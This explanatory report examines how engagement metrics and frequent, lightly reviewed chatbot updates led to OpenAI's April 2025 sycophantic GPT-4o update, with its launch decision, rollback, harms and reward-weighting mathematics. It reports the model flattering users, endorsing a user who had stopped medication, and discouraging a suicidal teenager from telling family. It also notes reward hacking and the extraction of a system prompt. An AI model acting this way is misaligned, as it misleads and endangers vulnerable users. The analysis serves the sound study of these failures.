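# Engagement Optimization and Frequent Model Updates in Consumer Chatbots as Sources of AI Safety Lapses

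## How consumer chatbots are updated and what safety frameworks promise

A consumer chatbot is a program that lets the general public converse with a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to write new text. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI told journalists that more than 1.2 billion people used it each week, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

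Developers launch major models under new names, usually with an announcement and a report on safety tests. Between launches, they also make consumer model updates, which are changes to the model or settings behind a public chatbot that don't involve launching a new named model. Many of these updates are trivial, but some alter how the chatbot responds to someone who is ill, furious or losing touch with reality. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because it flattered users and reinforced their anger and doubts. The incident raises the question of whether a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can change in ways that matter for safety without the review its developer promises for a major release.

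### How a deployed chatbot changes

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, and a developer can repeat this stage many times on the same pre-trained model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's post-training routine for ChatGPT. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else.) OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, if specific cover letters keep scoring higher than vague ones, the model learns to write specific letters.

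Each such score is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and gives each a weight. The weights can matter as much as the scores. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for likeability, while a flattering, less accurate one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80 per cent of the weight and likeability the rest, the blunt answer scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.66. At equal weights the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though accuracy is still measured the same way.

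One update can bundle many small adjustments to this process. OpenAI tests them separately, merges them into a single model and evaluates the result for launch. By May 2025 it had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness, without changing the model's name. OpenAI also updated later models after release. Its *Model Release Notes* record that it trained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to recognise signs of mental distress more accurately, and changed GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

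Before replacing its current model, OpenAI tests the candidate on a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour and ratings. For example, one user in a hundred might get the new model for a week while the rest keep the old one, and analysts then compare how often each group clicks thumbs-up. OpenAI also looks at which of two answers people prefer side by side, and at patterns of use. These patterns are tracked with engagement metrics, which measure how much or how often people use a product. One such metric is the next-day return rate, which is 40 per cent if 40 of every 100 people who open the chatbot on Monday come back on Tuesday.

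A developer can limit how it uses such numbers to make decisions. A guardrail metric measures possible harm, and if it worsens, the change does not ship, regardless of other results. A launch-blocking check is a test that must pass before release, rather than one whose result staff only record.

Retraining a model takes time and computing power. Operators can more easily change the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before every conversation, and one new sentence there can alter the answers of an entire service. Some edits are routine, such as OpenAI's May 2025 change to GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026 OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a more conversational default personality, which is much closer to the kind of change that had gone wrong in spring 2025.

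Numerical settings can have wide effects too. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and the operator sets how long they can spend on those steps. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered a third level, "Extended", by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. The release notes have no entry dated 10 January, but the entry announcing the repair describes both the intended change and the mistake.

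Features added around a model can also change how a chatbot behaves. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations, so the same model can give two people different answers to the same question. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. New features also arrive more often than new models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries under fourteen different dates in October 2026. Most concern things like payment methods or slide presentations, but on 28 October OpenAI began a trial for some American subscribers in which its always-on agents, called dots, send users text messages unprompted. An agent that starts conversations plays a different role in someone's day from one that waits for questions, even if the underlying model is the same.

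The model behind a chatbot can also change while the product name stays the same. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began moving ordinary ChatGPT conversations to GPT-6, with one version for most paying subscribers and another for users of the free and cheapest plans. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, conversations that had started on that model continued automatically on newer ones. Those newer models had their own launches, so the switch is not strictly a consumer model update, but it still changes the chatbot for a person in the middle of a long conversation. The model can also change within a conversation if a router, software that picks a model for each message, sends messages that show acute distress to a different model from the rest.

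Outside programmers face a similar problem when they use models through an API, the interface that lets their software send requests to a model. Many of the model names they use are aliases, which the provider can switch from one version to another. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. Only two of the nine providers examined in the paper published a central list showing which version each alias stood for.

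A model's behaviour can change considerably while its name stays the same. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested two OpenAI models for harmful and helpful behaviour through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) compares the results with those from SpiralBench, a test whose makers had run it on the same models in August. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, but GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed. GPT-4o's stable results make it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal, though this outside comparison cannot show what, if anything, OpenAI had changed.

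Often nobody outside the company knows what to look for after an update. A silent update is a change to a deployed chatbot that the company does not tell users about, or announces without describing what changed. OpenAI's first entry on a new version of its small model o4-mini, in June 2025, announced that the company had withdrawn it less than a week after deployment. A November 2024 entry consists of one sentence stating that the company had updated GPT-4o mini, with a list of the plans affected. OpenAI was more open about an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, writing that users tended to prefer the new version in experiments but that it could not yet explain exactly how the answers differed.

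### What developers promise for a major release

The promised review consists mainly of a set of tests and a public report. The tests are set out in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches them. METR, an organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023. According to its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first company policy appeared in September 2023, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and by December 2025 twelve had published one.

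Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. The developer tests a model for that ability, typically before deployment and sometimes also during training. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and add safeguards against misuse. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions under which the company will hold back deployment.

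OpenAI applied such a policy in August 2026. After tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

The threats that recur across the twelve policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's policy also covers harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA's covers persuasion. METR's list of the threats in each policy includes neither sycophancy nor emotional dependence on a chatbot.

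This emphasis follows from the purpose of the policies. OpenAI (2023) said its first Preparedness Framework was meant to protect against "catastrophic risks posed by increasingly powerful models". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the closest tracking for risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm be severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet new laws, gives an example of severe harm: a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that encourages thousands of people in separate bad decisions over several weeks may do a lot of damage without causing such an incident.

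Safety frameworks concerned with dangerous capabilities focus on launches because a larger or better-trained model may be able to do something no earlier model could, and a developer can run slow, specialised tests for a few launches a year. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI committed to publishing its findings with each release of a frontier model, the industry's term for the most capable models. In the same announcement, the company said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it was building automated tests to keep up. Those tests were for the dangerous capabilities in the framework, so a faster schedule did not by itself extend the testing to other harms.

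The public report is usually a system card, a document released around a launch in which the developer describes how it tested a model and its safeguards and what it found. In 2018, researchers proposed its forerunner, the model card, which describes a single machine-learning model in a standard format. Meta later argued for reporting on whole systems, reasoning that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) uses that history to argue that a card for the model alone is not enough.

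System cards now cover more than catastrophic risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of such documents, reports that the card for GPT-5 covers deception and sycophancy as well as biological risk and hacking. But a card describes the version that the developer tested, and the product keeps changing afterward. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one in the safety documents.

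Ordinary updates get some review, so a claim that an update escaped review rarely means that nobody checked it. According to OpenAI in May 2025, every candidate model for ChatGPT went through automated tests of ability and style, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests that could stop a launch, and an A/B test. The company reserved tests for catastrophic capabilities for models that might be at the frontier, limited red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) to those models and risky new kinds of product, and wrote system cards for "big new launches".

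### How an update can escape review, and when that breaks a promise

An update can avoid review because of a scope gap, meaning that the rules do not cover that kind of change or harm. For example, a company might be required to test every new model but not a new line in the system prompt that tells the chatbot to talk users out of leaving. Coverage depends largely on the release trigger, the condition in a framework or law that makes a new or changed model subject to evaluation or reporting. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance applies mainly to the model's weights, while many changes after deployment affect prompts, filters, routers and other parts of the surrounding system.

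A measurement gap occurs when reviewers examine a change but have no test for the harm it causes. For example, a retrained chatbot might pass every test on weapons and hacking but start agreeing with diabetics who want to stop taking insulin, and reviewers would miss this because they had no test for it.

When reviewers notice a problem but the company releases the change anyway because it gives other evidence more weight, the failure is one of judgement or of authority. For example, a tester might report that the new version encourages reckless gambling, and managers might still launch it because trial users gave it more thumbs-up ratings.

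The three failures need different remedies. A wider rule does little good if the tests it requires cannot detect the harm, and managers may still set aside the result of a better test. The failures can also occur together, and one can contribute to another. For example, a company has less reason to build a test for a harm that its rules leave out. Anyone can look for a scope gap by reading a published framework, but outsiders need to know which tests the developer ran to find a measurement gap. An overruled warning will usually stay inside the company unless the company or an employee discloses it.

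Harm does not establish that a developer broke a written commitment. The company with the manipulative system prompt has kept its rule about new models, and the one with the insulin problem has run every test it promised. Even the managers who ignored the gambling report have breached nothing unless a rule allowed that report to block the launch. A developer can also break a commitment without hurting anyone, for example by publishing a mandatory report on a harmless model a month late. A regulator or critic can hold a developer to a commitment it has broken, but when there is harm without a breach, they have to argue that the commitment should have been different.

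## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, from training to rollback

Most of the public evidence about the GPT-4o update comes from two OpenAI explanations and one newspaper investigation. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025. On 2 May it published a fuller account of how it had trained, tested and launched the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. The employees described a contest between candidate versions and a sharper warning before launch than the one OpenAI had acknowledged.

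### How OpenAI chose the new version

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had come to OpenAI from consumer technology companies and wanted to know how people used the product. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that hiring the firm was controversial, because colleagues who judged the company by its research demonstrations didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful.

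Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They were trying to improve its science, its coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI says the final version included fresher data, memory improvements and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in this way before, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But users' opinions had already shaped GPT-4o in another way. People involved in its training told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices.

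In an A/B test, OpenAI gave some users the handful of candidates that had scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Clicks therefore helped to train the model, and return visits helped to decide which finished candidate looked best. Neither OpenAI nor the employees described training GPT-4o directly to increase return visits, but choosing between versions can have a similar effect. If a company builds twenty versions that differ in how much they flatter, and flattery brings people back, the version with the most return visits will tend to be a flattering one, even if nobody set out to build it.

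### The checks and the decision to launch

HH did well on all but one of the routine checks that OpenAI ran on new ChatGPT models at the time.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations (could block a launch) | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
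| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff in hands-on use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and returned more often |

The safety result comes from the employees' description of how OpenAI narrowed down the candidate versions. OpenAI itself referred only to "positive evaluations" and published no scores.

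None of these checks measured sycophancy. The offline tests covered behaviour, but OpenAI later concluded that they weren't broad or deep enough to detect flattery. The blocking safety tests focused on people who try to misuse the model, for example by asking for help with an attack, but a flattering model can harm people who ask in good faith. It can encourage someone to put their savings into a doubtful business, which involves neither misuse nor dangerous information.

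OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that the assistant exists to help users and should not flatter them or agree with them all the time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies a user's manner or views. But none of this work had become part of the release process, so OpenAI had no routine way of finding out whether a new version followed its rule against flattery.

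A lack of methods is unlikely to explain why OpenAI had no sycophancy test. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, points to public datasets for testing sycophancy. The brief also says that OpenAI's safety work weakened before the update, noting that many safety researchers left in 2024 and that in April 2025 the Financial Times reported cuts to testing time. Those cuts may have left staff with less time to examine HH, but they don't explain the missing test, because sycophancy evaluations were not yet part of OpenAI's release process.

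Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests". He also asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Even a bad score might not have stopped the launch, because at the time OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) mostly to track progress, and it could have treated a sycophancy score the same way.

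The one unfavourable result came from hands-on trials by staff, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but employees recalled a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. The team found that the model went too far in keeping conversations going and in validating users, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

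Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI was referring only to formal test reports. The company acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Slack channel may have been part of that discussion. The difference still affects how one judges the launch, because a manager could reasonably discount a vague complaint about style, but a named problem that the company's Model Spec warned against deserved a closer look. OpenAI has not published the Slack messages, which would help settle the matter.

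The timing of the vibe check is also uncertain. OpenAI said it ran A/B tests once a model looked promising and had been through the safety checks, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the vibe check after HH had won its A/B test. In their account, Model Behavior was objecting to a candidate that had already beaten its rivals in tests with real users, which would have made its case harder to win.

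Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about HH, but the company launched it because trial users had responded well. A week later, OpenAI said this decision was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test made the Model Behavior team's warning easier to overrule. With such a test, the team could have shown, for example, that HH praised 60 out of 100 bad business plans when the previous version had praised 30. Instead, it had only its impressions to set against figures for preferences and return visits. Yet the missing test doesn't fully excuse the decision. OpenAI used vibe checks to find problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, but it set this warning aside because those methods had found nothing wrong.

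OpenAI reviewed the update before launch, so a gap in the scope of its routine review process explains less here. Whether its Preparedness Framework covered such an update is a separate question.

Much about the decision to release the update remains unknown. Georgetown Law asked who authorised it, how the update scored on OpenAI's safety measures and what score it needed. More evidence may emerge, because 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

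### Release, patch and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI wrote that the model would be better at choosing when to save memories and at solving scientific and technical problems. It also mentioned "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. It did not mention the new reward signal or the testers' doubts. OpenAI later admitted that it had said too little in the notes, and explained that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle. This was a silent update in the weaker sense of the term, because users knew that the model had changed but were not told about the most important change.

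Soon after the update, one user mockingly asked the chatbot whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) described a Reddit post in which the chatbot called a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. More worryingly, it told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

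These screenshots show that HH could endorse dangerous beliefs, but they don't show how often it did so or how many of the people it encouraged were really in trouble. Some users were baiting the model with absurd questions, and at least one was only pretending to have paranoid delusions. People also post the strangest answers they get and ignore the ordinary ones.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, its quickest remedy, to reduce the flattery while it prepared to replace HH.

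Willison compared ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the change, which a hacker known for getting around chatbots' restrictions had extracted. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, it told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and outside observers noted that it had been in the prompt since long before the update. The line had seemed a likely cause, particularly after Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that system prompts were too blunt a tool for controlling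 subtle behaviour, such as how a model disagrees with someone.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room at its San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back before paying subscribers, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

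HH was fully live for about three days, from the end of the rollout on Friday to the start of the rollback on Monday. Someone who received it early and lost it late could have used it for about five days, the last part of that time with the revised prompt. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short exposure could reach many people.

The response was fast in large part because the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, said people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant. A model that praised weak ideas a little too warmly would have produced fewer funny screenshots, and users might have taken weeks to notice the flattery.

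### The version that came back

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI had announced it on 27 March as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, with better coding and a clearer style. Willison complained that the company had released what looked like a significant upgrade with little more than a tweet. GG had also just taken second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Popularity with users therefore did not guarantee that a version was free of sycophancy, as Altman soon implied.

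Altman acknowledged the trouble with HH in a post on X, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", Fortune reported. HH was only one of those updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as another. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI described GG's behaviour as "more balanced", which may well have been true compared with HH. The company could have gone back to an even earlier version, but it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

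OpenAI had received some signs of trouble before it released HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that they had alerted the company to this new behaviour. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company could not see how widespread the problem was.

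GG became the default model again, and the newspaper reported that ChatGPT continued to act as an echo chamber for some people through the spring and summer. In August, OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5. The rollback had removed the most obvious flattery within a day, but Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes in how companies develop and train their models.

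Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These figures cover a much longer period than the withdrawn update, HH, was in use, so they don't measure the harm it caused. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in April 2025, had begun to talk with the chatbot about suicide in March. For some other users, the effects of their conversations lasted for weeks or months. Linking a particular crisis to HH would require knowing when the conversations took place and which version produced each answer, and the newspaper did not publish that information for the cases as a group.

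The count also doesn't show how many crises ChatGPT caused. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will experience psychosis or become suicidal whatever software they use. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, even though experts considered the new model safer. To estimate the effect of a particular version, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who used another version or none. Individual conversations can provide more direct evidence than the total. For example, ChatGPT sometimes suggested that Raine call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

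Later tallies have the same limitation. To Vima reported that by February 2026 a California judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users should proceed together. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said most of them involved GPT-4o. That model had been in service since May 2024 and had gone through many versions. Some users say it helped them, including a man in Arizona who says it talked him out of a suicide attempt.

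### Competing accounts of the cause

OpenAI's explanation became more complicated within three days. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Jang made a similar point on Reddit just after the rollback, saying the company had mistakenly given too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up clicks.

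On 2 May, OpenAI said its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the "primary reward signal" that had been limiting sycophancy. It did not specify what this signal measured. In the newspaper's simpler account, teams examined HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

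Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose the primary signal carries 60 per cent of the total weight in training. If engineers add a thumbs signal worth a quarter of the new total and shrink everything else in proportion, the primary signal falls to 45 per cent, although nobody decided that it mattered less. If users also tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, as OpenAI acknowledged they sometimes do, the model gets more reward for agreeing and less correction for it.

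The two explanations point to different remedies. If the thumbs signal had too much weight, engineers could reduce that weight. If several changes caused the problem together, testing each one separately could have missed it, and the finished model would need its own test for flattery.

OpenAI's statement that each change looked good alone is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the company had no release test for sycophancy. A change could have made the model slightly more flattering and still have looked like an improvement, and several such increases might have added up. Engineers could investigate this by retraining the April version with one change removed at a time and measuring how much each model flatters. Neither of OpenAI's explanations includes such a comparison, and when Georgetown Law reviewed the case in July 2025, the company had published only high-level summaries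 of its fixes.

A faulty training recipe also can't explain why OpenAI released the resulting model. Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem", and the launch decision supports his view. OpenAI had several candidates to choose from, and some of its staff disliked the winner. It could have kept GG in place while they investigated, with little downside beyond a delay.

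The biggest problem with blaming the thumbs signal alone is that GG was already too flattering. OpenAI said that the April update introduced the signal, but Altman had complained about more than one update. The signal may explain why HH flattered people more than GG did, but not why GG flattered them too much. OpenAI's statement of 29 April leaves some room for doubt, because it described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, and the clicks may have influenced GG less directly. The millions of head-to-head comparisons used to train earlier updates are another plausible source, since they also reward whichever answer a user happens to prefer at the time.

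## How user ratings used as a reward teach a model to agree

When someone clicks thumbs-up, the developer learns that one person liked one answer. But reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model writes during training, most of which no user has seen. The developer therefore has to guess what people would have thought of those answers.

### From a click to a reward

The usual solution is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate a new answer. It can learn from clicks on single answers or from people's choices between two answers. If users often clicked thumbs-up on replies that opened with praise, the reward model will give high scores to new replies that do the same, even on subjects those users never raised.

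The developer then combines this score with the others. In the simplest scheme, the total reward R for an answer is

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the answer's score on signal i and wᵢ is the weight of that signal. OpenAI has not published an equation, but a weighted sum is the plainest reading of its remark that the "relative weighting" of its signals shapes a model's behaviour.

An invented example shows how little weight a new signal needs to change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose someone asks whether their novel is ready to send to publishers. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The ratings have weight w, and the primary signal has weight 1−w.

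| Weight on ratings (w) | Total for candid answer | Total for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined reward once w passes about 0.29. A small increase in w from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore makes training favour the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still has 70 per cent of the total weight and still scores the candid answer higher.

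Flattery wins when the ratings' weight, w, exceeds a tipping point of a/(a+b), where a is how much higher the primary signal scores candour and b is how much higher the ratings score flattery. Here the tipping point is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. On a question with a checkable answer, the primary signal separates good answers from bad ones easily, so a is large and flattery wins only if the ratings carry a lot of weight. On a question about leaving a job or confronting a sister, a might be only 0.05, which lowers the tipping point to about 0.09. The same new signal could therefore change a model's personal advice without affecting its mathematics, and a developer who mostly tests mathematics and coding would see nothing wrong.

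*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one developer's reward model, which predicted whether users of a public chatbot would leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The developer compared three versions of the chatbot, trained with no weight, a moderate weight, or an aggressive weight on this prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly chosen users. Versions trained with more weight received more Love reactions, and the change showed mainly in the model's personality.

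The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to send a heart in reply to a warm goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The side effect was neither flattery nor a way to keep people talking. Ratings teach a model to do whatever earns good ratings, so they teach it to agree only to the extent that people reward agreement.

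### How much people reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried to measure how much people favor answers that agree with them. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful answers.

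The same team optimized answers to score higher on the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, which increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others. Later summaries often omit this mixed result and tend to cite the work as proof that human feedback causes sycophancy.

Three years later, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) raised the possibility that a preference for agreement might be harmless, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They therefore judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement before counting who had preferred which answers. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

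| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if the request were their own | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public on an open website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall gaps are small, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims. This weakens the idea that people simply like flattery.

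Chatbot Arena is the exception, and it is the dataset most like a consumer product. The site later became LM Arena, the leaderboard on which the March version of GPT-4o took second place. When its visitors made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, they favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide margin. The gap was 7.8 per cent for minor matters and 16.3 per cent for serious ones. The three datasets differ in their questions and instructions as well as their raters, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Still, a developer that trains on its own users' clicks is using data closer to Chatbot Arena votes than to annotators' judgements.

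### When optimisation increases agreement

A small bias in people's ratings need not stay small after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when it grows. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training against a reward model built from people's judgements.)

They start with a model before reinforcement learning, which gives each possible answer some probability. Training raises the reward while a penalty keeps the model close to where it began. In the ideal case, the result is

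new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Every answer gets a multiplier, and a higher reward means a larger one.

The first theorem shows how much training changes any behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim. The change equals the behaviour's covariance with the multiplier, divided by the multiplier's average, with both calculated over the old model's answers. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a larger multiplier, on average, than correcting ones.

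Suppose, as an invented example, that a model endorses a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and that the multiplier averages 1.5 for endorsements and 1 for corrections. Training raises the share of endorsements to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or about 27 per cent. From a starting share of 1 per cent, the same multipliers would raise it only to about 1.5 per cent. Training therefore adds little agreement where the model almost always corrects the user, and the most where its answers were already mixed.

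When optimization is weak, it's enough to compare average rewards. This comparison also explains the tipping point in the novel example. The primary signal favours candour by 0.2 and the ratings favour flattery by 0.5, so flattery's advantage in total reward is −0.2(1−w) + 0.5w, which becomes positive above the same w ≈ 0.29. Comparing averages also gives a precise meaning to OpenAI's remark that its primary signal had been limiting sycophancy. A signal does this if, on average, it scores corrections higher than agreement.

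Under strong optimisation, averages can be misleading because the multiplier grows exponentially with the reward. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can therefore outweigh many ordinary corrections. Even if a short training run doesn't increase sycophancy, a longer one with the same reward might.

The bias comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the reward model can reproduce people's preferences exactly, it favours agreement when the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning are above zero. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.) The reward model can therefore favour correction even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer wins nine comparisons with 55 per cent of the votes each time and loses a tenth with only 5 per cent. The nine wins contribute about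 +1.8 in total and the loss −2.9, so the average is below zero. A few comparisons in which raters firmly reject dangerous flattery can thus outweigh many narrow wins for agreement, provided that the data includes such cases.

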